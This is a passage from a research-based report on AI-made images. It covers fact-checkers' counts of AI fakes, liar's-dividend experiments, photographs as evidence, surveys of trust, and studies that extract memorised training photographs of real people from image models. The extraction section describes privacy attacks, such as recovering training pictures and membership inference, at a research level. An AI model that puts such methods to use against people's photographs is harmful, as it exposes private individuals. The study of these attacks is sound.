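The fact-checkers judged that 46 items (41.1%) had substantive potential to cause or contribute to a specific harm, and that 66 (58.9%) had little or none. (AI use was also certain or nearly so in 46 items, but that is a separate count.) Of the 66, 19 were about trivial topics, 17 were only narrowly inaccurate (one fewer than in the count above), and 24 were believed by too few people, according to the evidence. In the other six, the believers lacked the capacity and motivation to act.

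The possible harms range from scams and bad health advice to abuse, vigilante violence and damage to people's dealings with the police. The researchers also sorted them by whom they could affect, which was a specific individual in one case, individuals of no particular group in eight, members of a group such as Jews, Muslims or trans people in ten, and all or a large part of society in 39. These add up to 58, more than the 46 items, presumably because one item can have several possible effects.

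Two thirds of the possible harms therefore affect society at large, including changes in political attitudes and in support for climate policy. These are also the hardest to verify. A scam victim can show a bank statement, but a change in political attitudes takes years and has many causes. The total of 46 counts a scam and a change in political attitudes as one item each, and it includes harms that could have happened, whether or not they did.

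Politics came up in 71 of the 112 items. The most common political fakes were videos of well-known figures announcing policies that did not exist, so the results depend heavily on video. Invented scenes were the other main type. Among the still images, a fake picture of a protest in Turkey drew more than 11 million views, and one that placed the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein in Israel drew more than 6 million. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues caution that an item's spread is a limited guide to its potential for harm.

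### AI fakes compared with cheapfakes

Claims with confirmed or suspected AI involvement made up 24% of Full Fact's published fact checks in the study period, compared with 8% a year earlier. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), an article from 5 October by Joseph O'Leary, one of the study's authors, repeats this finding, giving the share as "nearly a quarter". The phrase "true scale of AI fakery" in the article's title is too strong, because the share depends on what fact-checkers choose to check.

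It is also unclear what total the 24% refers to. If it were the 112 items as a share of all articles, the total would be about 470, but Full Fact published more than 750 fact checks and related pieces in 2025 alone, according to its annual report, *A system under strain* (2026). The percentage must be based on a narrower set of articles or include AI cases outside the 112. The upward trend is clearer. Suspected AI cases rose from four in November 2024 to at least 27 in October 2025, according to the same report.

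The annual report also states that misleading use of genuine information is more common than fabrication. Typical examples are statistics without a baseline and misleading bar charts in election leaflets. The finding covers claims of every kind, so it does not show that old photographs with false captions outnumber AI pictures. Several other groups have counted visual fakes more directly, though none took a random sample of what people see.

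| Source | What it counted | Share made with AI |
|---|---|---|
| *AMMeBa* | media in fact checks, mostly images, up to November 2023 | a minority; simple methods such as false context still made up the majority |
| LSE | 402 items of visual misinformation from elections in four countries | a majority in the United States, a minority in Britain, France and Belgium |
| The Jerusalem Post | 592 fact checks from the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 | about a fifth; more than 70% was real material out of context |
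| The Quint | one Indian team's fact checks from the first weeks of the 2026 Iran war | nearly half |

*AMMeBa* (2024) is a two-year study in which human raters sorted the images in a large sample of published fact checks. It found that AI images became common only some time after the press began warning about them. The election counts come from *Seeing is believing* (2025), a London School of Economics blog post. Its samples are small, with only 24 items from Belgium. The Jerusalem Post reported on a study by the Israeli Internet Association, which drew on 50 fact-checking organisations in 23 countries.

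The Quint's *How AI Is Reshaping the Future of Warfare* covers the war that began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The rise from a fifth to nearly half in nine months is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the earlier figure combines 50 organisations and the later one comes from a single team, which may see different material or prefer to write about AI. That team's count includes video as well as still images. Other observers saw the same trend. According to EBU's *AI on the frontlines*, Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify, the BBC's fact-checking team, said on 4 March that the war might already have set a record for viral AI videos and images in a conflict.

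Cheapfakes still circulate alongside AI fakes. Tuquero (2026) writes in *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation*, a guide for the American fact-checking site PolitiFact, that false images of the war were often either AI-made or old footage presented as new. If The Quint's figure is typical, about half of the checked claims about the war did not involve AI images, even though AI fakes were common.

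### Whether the fear of AI misinformation is overstated

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown. They said supply had never limited the reach of misinformation, because false stories were already plentiful and easy to make, yet most people saw few of them, while a small minority who wanted them read a lot. They therefore expected additional misinformation to go mostly unread. They also argued that more convincing fakes would make little difference, because crude fakes and false captions already satisfied the people who wanted to believe them.

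Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reached a similar conclusion in 2024 after reviewing 78 election deepfakes. About half were not meant to deceive anyone, and people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, also studied the 2024 elections. An earlier study by the institute had found limited evidence that AI had stopped a candidate from winning, according to the technology news site DIGIT. The institute expressed more concern in a later report, which found that AI content had amplified conspiracy theories and other harmful narratives, according to Computing's *AI-generated content amplified harmful narratives during global elections* (2024). Politicians, especially women, were targeted with pornographic deepfakes, and some voters mistook genuine political material for AI output, harms that can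 occur even when an election's result doesn't change.

The Online Information Advisory Committee (2026), which British law required the regulator Ofcom to set up, wrote in October that the threats from overreacting to misinformation were perhaps even greater than those from misinformation itself. Its members put special weight on freedom of expression.

Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues see a dispute much like last century's over media effects. After the First World War, scholars thought that film, radio and the press had powerful effects on opinion. Studies from the 1940s found limited effects, and later researchers looked for the audiences and circumstances in which the effects were large. The British team takes this last approach, but its results give the sceptics some support, since 24 of its 112 items did not matter because too few people believed them.

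Evidence from 2026 weakens some parts of the sceptical argument more than others. Many people who spread false pictures evidently switched to AI, which they would have had little reason to do if cheapfakes served just as well. One advantage of a generator is that it can show events for which no photograph exists. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), a survey of such cases, includes AI-made images of airliners landing at a burning Beirut airport. A generator can also give a false picture the look of a trusted source. In July 2026 Google launched an experimental image generation tool in Google Earth and withdrew it within a day. Press tests showed how misleading scenes could spread from a familiar map.

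The share of AI fakes can rise without an increase in overall misinformation, since AI pictures could have replaced falsely captioned old photographs. Fact-check counts cannot show whether misinformation has increased, because a team with a fixed staff that checks more AI pictures has to check fewer other things.

BBC Verify found that AI-made videos and manipulated satellite images of the 2026 Iran war had drawn hundreds of millions of views, according to UNB's *AI-generated misinformation about Iran war spreads widely online*. That total includes repeat views and views by people who recognised the fakes, and most of it may come from video. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach and Pröllochs, 2025) compared AI-made posts with others among 91,452 misleading posts on X that users had flagged through Community Notes. The AI posts tended to come from smaller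 accounts but were more likely to go viral. They were also more often entertainment, and slightly less believable and less harmful. So easily made, eye-catching pictures can overcome a small following, which counts against the idea that AI does nothing for reach. The finding on believability supports the sceptics, but it predates the generators of 2026.

The 2023 argument underrated how money connects supply to reach. Ward's (2026) Euronews article, *How misinformation and AI deepfakes on social media are reshaping the Iran war*, attributes the false material partly to state narratives and partly to individuals who wanted clicks and revenue. The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI's role in fake news* reports that AI helped to drive some of the false stories after the 2024 Southport murders, and that British researchers found the people behind them mainly wanted to make money. More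 supply does produce more reach when each attempt costs almost nothing, because someone who earns money from views can post fifty AI pictures and needs only one of them to spread.

Demand for images still has a large effect on the spread of fakes. *The first AI war*, from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), describes the early hours of the June 2025 war, when people in Iran flooded social media with their own graphic photographs. EDMO looked for recycled images and found none, which it explains by the real photographs already meeting the demand. Some users called these genuine photographs fake, an example of the liar's dividend. AI-made scenes of a destroyed Tel Aviv appeared soon after Iran struck back and spread where people wanted pictures that did not exist.

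The fear of AI fakes is probably overstated for elections and better founded for fraud and violence. Changing an election result takes thousands of changed votes, and the studies of 2024 found little sign that AI fakes had caused this. A scam or an assault can happen when only one person believes something false, so a larger supply of convincing fakes raises the risk even if almost everyone ignores them. No comparable study has tested how the generators of 2026 affect the outcome of a national election.

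### What an altered picture does to memory

Most of this evidence concerns what people share or believe at the time, but a picture might also change what they remember. Pataranutaporn and Archiwaranguprok (2024) tested this in *Synthetic Human Memories*, a study led from the MIT Media Lab, with 200 participants in four groups of 50. Everyone looked at original photographs and then did an unrelated task. One group then saw the same photographs again, while the other three saw AI-edited versions, AI videos made from the originals, or AI videos made from the edited versions. The researchers then tested what participants remembered of the originals.

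The AI-edited material produced more false memories, and videos made from edited photographs had the strongest effect. People who saw those videos had 2.05 times as many false memories as the group that saw the originals twice, and were 1.19 times as confident in them. Edited still images had a smaller effect.

The researchers worry about innocent edits as well as deliberate fakes. In one of their hypothetical examples, a person brightens a family photograph, forgets the edit and later remembers the day as happier than it was. In another, a phone automatically removes bystanders from a photograph that later becomes relevant to a crime, and its owner unknowingly gives false testimony.

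The participants took the memory test in the same session, so the result does not show whether the false memories would last a week or survive a correction. They had also seen the true version first, so the altered one competed with a real memory. Somebody who sees a fake picture of a distant war usually has no memory of the event to distort. They might accept the fake more easily because nothing contradicts it, or doubt it more easily because it comes from a stranger. Misremembering a detail in a photograph is also very different from holding a false political belief, and even more different from acting on one. An experiment that tested lasting belief would show people false news pictures, correct some of them, and question everyone again weeks later.

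## Experiments on real evidence dismissed as fake, and the evidence on trust

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" in a 2019 article on deepfakes. It means the benefit that someone caught on a genuine recording can get by calling it fake. They also noted that this benefit grows as the public learns more about deepfakes, so campaigns that warn people about fakes also help liars.

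People dismissed real evidence as fake before AI image generators existed. In 2017 Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to photographs of police violence in Catalonia by saying he had seen fake photos dating back to 2012. That year an American mayor, Jim Fouts, called recordings of his insulting remarks "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were authentic. Defence lawyers have since argued that evidence might be AI-generated. A lawyer for Guy Reffitt, who took a handgun to the Capitol riot of January 2021, made this argument, but the jury convicted him.

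*Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), an article about the International Criminal Court, gives the example of a commander who faces a video of himself giving an unlawful order and replies that someone cloned his voice. The claim can have procedural value even if it doesn't persuade the judges, presumably because the prosecution has to use time and expert witnesses to answer it. Politicians have to persuade voters, and researchers can test whether their denials do so.

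### Five experiments with real scandals

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which a politician had made an insensitive or embarrassing remark, usually about race, ethnicity or gender. The *Supporting Material for "The Liar's Dividend"* names the four politicians as Jesse Jackson and John Murtha, both Democrats, and Tim James and Todd Akin, both Republicans. The researchers chose politicians who were neither in office nor running for it, so that the experiments would not influence a real vote. Some participants watched a subtitled clip of about ten seconds, and others read a transcript of it.

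The researchers then randomly assigned participants to see different responses from the politician. In the control groups he stayed silent. The other participants read a denial that the researchers had written in one of two styles. The first, which they call informational uncertainty, appealed to general confusion. Williamson's *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability* gives its wording as "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there." The second, oppositional rallying, blamed opponents who would say anything to hurt the politician and appealed to his supporters' loyalty. Participants then rated how willing they would be to support, defend, vote for and donate to him, and the researchers combined the four answers into one score.

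| Date | People | Scandal shown as | Gain in support from denying, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 2,503 | text or video | text: 0.19 (uncertainty), 0.15 (rallying); video: no clear gain |
| Spring 2021 | 2,518 | text | 0.08 (uncertainty, borderline); a gain for rallying |
| October 2021 | 2,996 | text | 0.10 (uncertainty), compared with an apology |
| November 2022 | 4,432 | text or video | text: 0.24 (uncertainty), 0.21 (rallying); video: 0.14 (rallying only) |
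| November 2022 | 2,838 | text | gains for both denials |

Across the four experiments that compared a denial with silence, denying a scandal reported in text raised support for the politician by an average of 0.17 standard deviations when the denial appealed to uncertainty and 0.21 when it rallied supporters. That would move a median respondent to about the 57th or 58th percentile of support. In the first experiment, 44% of people who read about the scandal and heard nothing from the politician said they would not support him, compared with 32% to 34% of those who received either denial. Denials also raised his support among the rival party's supporters, though a little less than among his own party's.

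It is less clear that mentioning misinformation made the denial more effective. The October 2021 experiment compared the uncertainty denial with an apology and with a flat denial that said nothing about fake news. The uncertainty denial beat the apology, but its lead over the flat denial was 0.06 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Schiff and colleagues accept that liars may gain no more today than they did in the past. It is also possible that even flat denials now work better because people have heard so much about fakes. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because nobody ran it decades earlier for comparison.

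It is also unclear how the denials worked. Three of the experiments found no significant change in whether people believed the scandal. In the last one, people were asked more plainly whether the politician "really said" the words, and 44% believed it after silence, compared with 35% or 36% after a denial. Denials reduced belief modestly there, but they may also have worked because some people like a politician who fights back.

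In the spring 2021 experiment, some participants also read a fact-check rejecting the politician's denial, and among them his gain disappeared. The gain was only 0.08 without the fact-check, so this is weak evidence that fact-checks work.

The scandals in the survey were old embarrassments rather than crimes, and each denial came seconds after the accusation. A real politician usually answers later, after the audience has heard other people's comments, so the liar's dividend may be smaller outside a survey. It could also be larger for a sitting president whose party and friendly media repeat the denial for weeks.

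### Video, and what to expect of still images

Denials did much worse against video, bringing no clear gain in three of the four comparisons. The exception was the rallying denial in November 2022, just after the midterm elections, when party feeling was high. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had also fallen, from 22% in the first experiment to 8% in this one.

The first experiment's video result is less certain than it looks. The 1,254 video viewers were split into three groups of about 420, so a true gain of 0.14 standard deviations would reach statistical significance only about half the time. The experiment does show that denials worked less well against video than against text, because the researchers tested that difference directly, though it only just reached significance. Part of the difference may come from the wording of the denials, since calling a video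 a deepfake accuses someone of making one, while calling a written story false doesn't accuse anyone of faking it.

A German experiment has since found a different result for video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people genuine footage of one of two American state politicians slurring their words, and asked them to imagine it came with a claim that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read either a statement calling the video a deepfake or an apology. Those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership much higher than those who read the apology, at 4.39 against 2.97 on a seven-point scale for one politician and 4.07 against 3.01 for the other.

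The comparison with an apology explains much of that. Someone who apologises for being drunk at work confirms that he was, so anyone who denies it will look more competent. The American researchers compared denials of video evidence with silence, which leaves the question open, so the two results do not contradict each other. Grohmann and colleagues estimated that 0.20 points of the 1.22-point gain, about a sixth, came from people believing that the footage was fake. Their experiment had no group in which the politician stayed silent, and most participants were students, who could not vote for either politician and had probably never heard of them.

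The most worrying result is that people who read the politician's apology were, on average, still undecided about whether one of the two genuine videos was real, even though the politician had admitted the incident. They gave the video an average of 4.09 on a scale where 1 meant "not technically manipulated" and 4 meant undecided.

Neither team tested photographs, which probably fall between text and video, perhaps closer to text. A photograph has no sound or movement, so it can rarely show that somebody said something, and it depends on a caption for its date, place and meaning. Dastis attacked the Catalan photographs on this basis when he suggested that they might be old. Good image generators also reached the public before good video generators, so a claim that a photograph is AI-made sounds more plausible than the same claim about a video.

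People already doubt genuine photographs without a politician's encouragement. *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic* describes an experiment in which 1,800 people judged political images that had circulated on social media, half of them genuine photographs and half AI-made. They called 59% of the images AI-made and misjudged 36% of the genuine photographs. They were especially likely to reject a genuine photograph that conflicted with their party loyalties, so a politician who dismissed one as a deepfake would find his own supporters receptive. A proper test of whether such denials work for still images would show people the same scandal as text, photograph and video, and compare denial with silence in each format.

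### Why a photograph counts as evidence

A photograph supports a claim to the extent that it is likelier to exist if the claim is true than if it is false. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio. For an event $H$ and a photograph $E$ that seems to show it,

$$\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(\text{not }H\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. The last is the odds a person gave the event before seeing the picture, and multiplying the two gives the odds afterwards.

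Suppose an anonymous account posts a photograph of a mayor taking an envelope of cash from a builder. Before seeing it, a resident thought there was a 10% chance that she took bribes from him, or odds of 1 to 9. Assume that such a photograph would surface in half of the cases in which a mayor took bribes. When a convincing fake required days of skilled work, one might have surfaced in only 1 in 200 of the cases in which the mayor took none. The photograph would then be 100 times as likely to surface if she took bribes (0.5 divided by 0.005). The odds become 100 to 9, and the resident should be about 92% sure that she took them.

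If anyone with a grudge can make the same picture in a minute, a fake might surface in 1 in 10 of the innocent cases. The ratio then drops to 0.5 divided by 0.1, which is 5, and the odds become 5 to 9, a probability of about 36%. Even if the photograph is genuine and unchanged, it now justifies an investigation rather than a resignation.

More evidence can make up the loss. A second photograph from an independent source, also with a ratio of 5, raises the combined ratio to 25 and the probability to 74%. A second photograph from the same anonymous account adds little, because whoever faked the first could have faked the second.

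The ratio falls most for pictures that somebody has a strong motive to fake, such as those of scandals and atrocities, where photographs used to be most valuable as proof. Hardly anyone would bother to fake a photograph of a broken streetlight, so it is almost as good evidence as ever. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) similarly argues that courts, banks and newsrooms built many of their checks when certain proofs were hard to forge and therefore informative.

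The strength of a denial as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more often innocent people deny than guilty people do. An innocent mayor would nearly always deny an incriminating photograph. If guilty mayors used to keep quiet because nobody would believe them, a denial was a fair sign of innocence. As more guilty people deny, a denial becomes weaker evidence, and honest people are less likely to be believed. Schiff and colleagues suspect that public figures who have to rebut actual deepfakes may get no "truth-teller's dividend".

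### What the philosophers think is lost

The philosopher Don Fallis similarly argues that a recording carries information because it would be unlikely to exist if the event had not happened, and that deepfakes make recordings of events that never happened more likely. On this account, people can lose knowledge without believing a fake. Someone who sees genuine footage of a massacre and reasonably withholds judgement fails to learn a truth they would once have learned from it.

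Regina Rini thinks that recordings also served as an "epistemic backstop" for testimony, the source of most of what people know. Recordings can settle disputes between witnesses, and the chance of having been recorded makes people more truthful. A senator who might be on tape, for example, is more careful about what he later says happened in a meeting. If anyone can dismiss a tape, he has less reason to be careful, so testimony becomes less reliable even about events that nobody recorded.

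Joshua Habgood-Coote objects that both accounts credit the camera for reliability that came from people. Photographers have faked pictures since the nineteenth century, and viewers could rely on photographs because of social practices, such as editors firing photographers who faked pictures, agencies setting rules on retouching, and readers knowing which newspapers to believe. If so, generators add pressure to practices that have always needed upkeep, and talk of a collapse of knowledge draws attention away from the people deepfakes harm directly, such as the women in pornographic ones.

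Some recent evidence fits this view. In March 2024, a news presenter posted an AI-made voice recording as a private conversation of Sudan's General al-Burhan. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined the replies and found that only 10.3% mentioned AI. People mostly judged the recording by who had posted it and whether it suited their politics, and some believed the voice but rejected the presenter's account of it. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* likewise lists a picture's plausibility, its publisher's framing and outside corroboration as factors in whether people treat it as proof.

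The likelihood ratio helps to locate the disagreement between Habgood-Coote and Rini. How often false photographs surface depends on how hard they are to make and on what happens to people who get caught. Generators have made them much easier to make but have left the consequences largely unchanged. A news agency's photograph therefore keeps a high ratio, because a photographer who fakes one can lose a career, and Habgood-Coote seems right about such pictures. Rini's worry applies fully to a bystander's phone picture from an anonymous account, where there was never much risk of punishment for faking. Such footage can be important in cases of police violence and war crimes where no agency photographer was present.

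If trust rests on institutions, a fake does more damage when an institution publishes it than when an anonymous account does. In January 2026 the White House posted a photograph of a protester's arrest in Minnesota, altered so that the woman appeared to be weeping. The homeland security secretary had already posted the unaltered picture, in which she looked calm, so reporters could compare the two. A White House official replied to critics that "the memes will continue." Few people needed the altered picture to form an opinion of the arrest, but it gives a defence lawyer or a foreign government a better reason to question the next official photograph, even a genuine one.

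In February 2024 a biology journal carelessly published a paper containing an AI-made drawing with nonsense labels, which showed a rat with impossibly large genitals. The drawing had passed peer review, and the journal retracted the paper within days, after readers had ridiculed it. The drawing was obviously wrong, but a fabricated microscope image would be much harder to catch. Readers of a scientific paper rarely have the original samples, so they depend on the journal's checks even more than newspaper readers depend on an editor's.

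### Surveys of trust

A much-quoted British poll doesn't show whether people trust less than they used to, or whether AI is the reason. YouGov ran it for Full Fact at the end of March 2026, asking a representative sample of UK adults, "Generally speaking, how concerned, if at all, are you about misinformation related to politics?" About 32% were very concerned and 48% fairly concerned, or 80% in all. Full Fact also reports that 48% said misinformation had affected their trust in political institutions over the past year.

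Press accounts disagree about who this second 48% are. In Full Fact's own report, they are 48% of the four fifths of adults who are concerned, or about 38% of all adults. Likewise, the 42% whose confidence in free and fair elections suffered are about 34% of all adults, and the 27% who said they became less or more likely to vote are about 22%. The first 48%, who are "fairly concerned", are a share of all adults.

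The question also covered all kinds of misinformation, and it concerned political institutions rather than news or photographs. It asked people to judge why they had changed their minds, which people do poorly.

Respondents to the same poll rated how much they would trust various sources "to provide accurate and reliable information". Government department websites were the only source that more people trusted than distrusted, with net trust of plus 16 points. Mainstream media and people's own members of parliament both scored minus 25, AI tools minus 52, political parties minus 77 and social media platforms minus 80. A single round of polling cannot show whether trust in any of these sources has fallen.

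Repeated surveys show that trust in news fell mostly before image generators existed. In Gallup's polls of Americans, the share with "a great deal" or "a fair amount" of trust in the mass media to report the news "fully, accurately and fairly" was 72% in 1976, 32% in 2016 and 28% in 2025. Of that 44-point fall, 40 points came before anyone used the word deepfake. In Britain, the Reuters Institute at Oxford found that the share of people who thought they could trust most news most of the time fell from 51% in 2015 to 28% in 2020. It then recovered to the mid-thirties and stayed there through 2025, while image generators spread.

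One British survey result fits the AI explanation better. Full Fact cites an OECD survey in which the share of people in Great Britain with low or no trust in the media rose from 48% in 2021 to 65% in 2023. In the middle of that period, text-to-image generators reached the public, but two prime ministers also fell from office in one year. The survey cannot show whether either affected trust.

Experiments are better at isolating a cause, and they have found little effect on trust. In the American studies, a politician's false denial did not lower trust in the media compared with silence, perhaps because only 23% to 33% of the control groups trusted the media. Trust was lower after a denial than after an apology, but the apology may have raised trust by confirming that the press was right. Grohmann and colleagues also found no effect. In their data, people who thought the genuine video was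 fake trusted the media somewhat less (a correlation of −0.20), but their distrust could as easily have caused the suspicion as resulted from it.

All of these experiments measure the effect of a single exposure. Years of seeing fakes, and of hearing politicians call real pictures fake, might lower trust in ways a ten-minute survey would not detect. The repeated surveys would eventually show such a decline, but researchers could not easily separate it from the effects of everything else that has made people angry with the press.

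### The cost of doubting everything

Someone who decides to believe no picture is safe from fakes, but treats every photograph as if its likelihood ratio were 1. The resident in the earlier example would stay at 10% even if the mayor had taken the money and three strangers had photographed her doing it. Ferrara describes credulity and cynicism as two ways to fail, and warns that both help people who want to escape accountability.

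Participants in *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic* caught 82% of the AI images and rejected 36% of the genuine ones. If one picture in twenty in somebody's feed were AI-made and they judged as those participants did, then out of 100 pictures they would catch about 4 of the 5 fakes and wrongly reject 34 of the 95 genuine photographs. Nearly nine out of ten of the pictures they suspected would be genuine. People are probably less suspicious when scrolling than when a researcher has asked them to look for AI, so this overstates how often they reject genuine photographs in everyday life. But a viewer who has taken the usual advice to be on guard is in much the same position as the participants.

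Suspicion can also make people stop listening. In a poll of 13- to 17-year-olds that Full Fact ran with the charity Internet Matters in November 2025, 60% said they ignored what politicians and parties say because they did not know whether they could trust them. Some of this is ordinary teenage indifference that respondents put down to distrust. The result still matters in Britain, where the government plans to lower the voting age to 16.

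Education about AI can increase this kind of doubt, as Chesney and Citron feared. Dobber, of the University of Amsterdam, reports an experiment in which 897 Canadian adults became more inclined to classify online news as false after watching videos explaining what ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can do.

Labels may have a similar side effect. In the experiments in *It Works When It Works*, people who had seen labelled AI images became more sceptical of later AI images without a label. But the labels also made unlabelled images seem more authentic by contrast, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

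*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) reports that some forms of instruction improved people's ability to spot AI-made images by up to 13 percentage points without reducing their trust in real ones. Evaluations of such training should also count the real photographs that people reject, because a course that only makes people warier would also help them catch more fakes.

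## Photographs of real people recovered from image models

Some image generators can produce near-copies of photographs from their training data, including photographs of real people. Researchers call this memorisation. A trained model consists of numbers adjusted during training rather than stored pictures, and most training pictures leave only general patterns in those numbers, such as how light falls on a face.

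Recovering a photograph from a model matters most when the person shown never meant it to be public. LAION, the public collection used to train several open-weight models, has included medical photographs of patients that somebody had released by mistake.

### The extraction study of 2023

Early developers did not expect much memorisation. The Google team behind Imagen wrote that they did "not find overfitting to be an issue", and researchers in sensitive fields had suggested sharing generated pictures instead of real ones to protect the people shown. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023; usually cited as Carlini and colleagues) tested whether someone with ordinary access to a generator, who also knew some of the training captions, could recover training pictures from it.

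The main target was Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open-weight model trained on 160 million captioned pictures from the public web. A generated copy never matches the original in every pixel, so the team needed a rule for what counted. They measured the distance between two pictures $a$ and $b$ as

$$\ell_2(a,b)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2},$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the colour values at the same position, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $d$ is the number of values. Identical pictures have a distance of 0, and saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG moves it by about 0.02. The team counted a generated picture as a copy if it was within 0.15 of a training picture. This is a strict rule. A generated portrait of Barack Obama that anyone would recognise was more than 0.3 from every training picture, so it did not count.

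The team generated 500 pictures for each of 350,000 captions, or 175 million pictures. They found 94 training pictures that met the distance rule, and 13 more that people judged to be near-copies. These add up to 107, although the paper gives the total as 109. A recognisable person was the main subject of 58% of the recovered pictures. For example, prompting the model with the name of the American evangelist Ann Graham Lotz produced her Wikipedia portrait, at a distance of 0.031.

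The team succeeded with 94 of 350,000 captions, or about one in 3,700. Because they had chosen the captions of the most repeated pictures, the rate for a typical training picture must be far lower. But the search covered only a small part of the training data, so the model had probably memorised more pictures than the team found.

Imagen did worse than Stable Diffusion, reproducing 23 of its 1,000 most repeated training pictures. The comparison is not quite fair, because those pictures were repeated more often than the 350,000 tested on Stable Diffusion. In a second, more convincing test, the team tried to extract the 500 most unusual pictures in Imagen's training data and recovered three, each of which appeared there only once. The same test on 10,000 unusual pictures in Stable Diffusion's data recovered none. Nasr and colleagues attribute the difference to Imagen's larger network, longer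 training and smaller training set. A picture can therefore leak without being repeated, which puts private, unusual photographs at risk.

### Why repeated pictures are the likeliest to be memorised

Training pushes the network towards the noise estimate with the smallest possible squared error, which is

$$\varepsilon^*(x_t,c)=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x_t,c]}{\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}},$$

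where $\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x_t,c]$ is the average of the training pictures with caption $c$, weighted by how well each one fits the noisy picture $x_t$. As the noise falls, one training picture fits much better than the rest and takes over the average. A network that reached this minimum exactly would therefore only ever reproduce its training pictures.

Real networks are far too small to store all their training pictures, which is why they can make new ones. Stable Diffusion 1.4 had 890 million adjustable numbers for 160 million pictures, fewer than six per picture. Training uses this limited capacity where it most reduces the total error. A picture that appears 100 times counts 100 times in that total, so memorising it helps about 100 times as much as memorising one that appears once.

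Most of the pictures that Stable Diffusion copied had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. The team had searched only among repeated pictures, so this alone does not show that repetition caused the copying. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) gives better evidence from a controlled experiment, which repeated some of the pictures in a small training set. The model memorised those disproportionately while still generating new pictures from the rest.

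Captions seem to matter about as much. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) summarises earlier work in which copying was common in models that take text and much rarer in models that do not. A caption that always appears with the same picture works like a label for it, and the name of a moderately well-known person whose portrait many websites have copied is close to being one.

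### Measurements on newer models

Exact copies seem to have become rarer since Stable Diffusion 1.4, but partial copies have not gone away. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found that newer systems, even some whose makers had removed duplicates, still reproduced "template verbatims", which are training pictures left largely intact with some part altered. *The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) tested 197 of Webster's prompts on Stable Diffusion 2 with a stricter statistical test. It confirmed none of the 164 source pictures as copied. But 189 of the prompts produced pictures that were far closer to a group of similar training pictures than those from unrelated prompts were, with a median similarity of 0.72 against 0.09. Most of the source pictures were a flooring company's product photographs. The equivalent for a person would be a known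 portrait with a different background.

Stable Diffusion 3 copied less than earlier models in *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026). Of 500 requests known to trigger copying in those models, only 39 gave a result above a similarity threshold of 0.3. Because the requests were found using the earlier models, the test would miss any picture that only Stable Diffusion 3 had memorised.

Autoregressive models may leak more than diffusion models. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, recovered 698 training pictures from one such model, 36 from a second and 5 from a third. They had to give the model part of each picture to complete, so an attacker would need to have part of the photograph already. The three were research models trained on ImageNet, a public collection of pictures mostly of objects and animals.

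The same study tested how well software can tell whether a given picture was in a model's training data. At a false positive rate of 1%, the software identified 95% of the training pictures of the most exposed autoregressive model, compared with 6% for diffusion models under comparable attacks. Such a test can confirm that somebody's photograph was in a sensitive collection, such as one of patients with a particular disease, although it doesn't reveal any new pictures. It could also help people prove that a company trained on their photographs.

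A model can also learn a face without memorising any one photograph of it. *MMDT* (2025) tested text-to-image models on 994 training pictures linked to people's names and found no evident pixel-level copying, but strong memorisation of what the pictures showed. To measure this for faces, *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) gave four open-weight models the names of 1,269 people with Wikipedia pages, generated four pictures for each name, and used face-recognition software to compare them with a real photograph of that person.

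The models produced better likenesses of more famous people (correlations of 0.36 to 0.53, depending on the model). Stable Diffusion XL reproduced faces more faithfully than the newer Flux models did. Alper and colleagues also developed a check that needs no real photograph. If a model has learned a person's face, it tends to draw the same face every time it is given the name; otherwise, the face changes each time. For the least famous tenth of the sample, this check could barely distinguish real names from made-up ones. So these models probably cannot draw a private person from a name alone, unless that person shares the name with somebody famous.

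All four models date from 2023 or 2024. The makers of the leading hosted generators of 2026 do not publish their training images, so outsiders cannot check the output against those images for copies.

### New pictures made from public photographs

A user can breach someone's privacy by uploading photographs of that person and asking for new ones, without recovering anything from the training data. Users of Grok did this to women who had posted ordinary pictures of themselves. The model needs to have learned only what people look like in general, because the uploaded photograph supplies the face.

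Memorisation mainly exposes people whose pictures appear many times in the training data, most of whom are public figures, while making new pictures from an upload can affect anybody with one clear photograph online or on a classmate's phone. Even if a developer removed every trace of a person from a model, a user could still upload a photograph of that person and have the model put their face into a new scene. Better training data and private training methods therefore help only against models leaking their training photographs.

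### Removing duplicates and training with differential privacy

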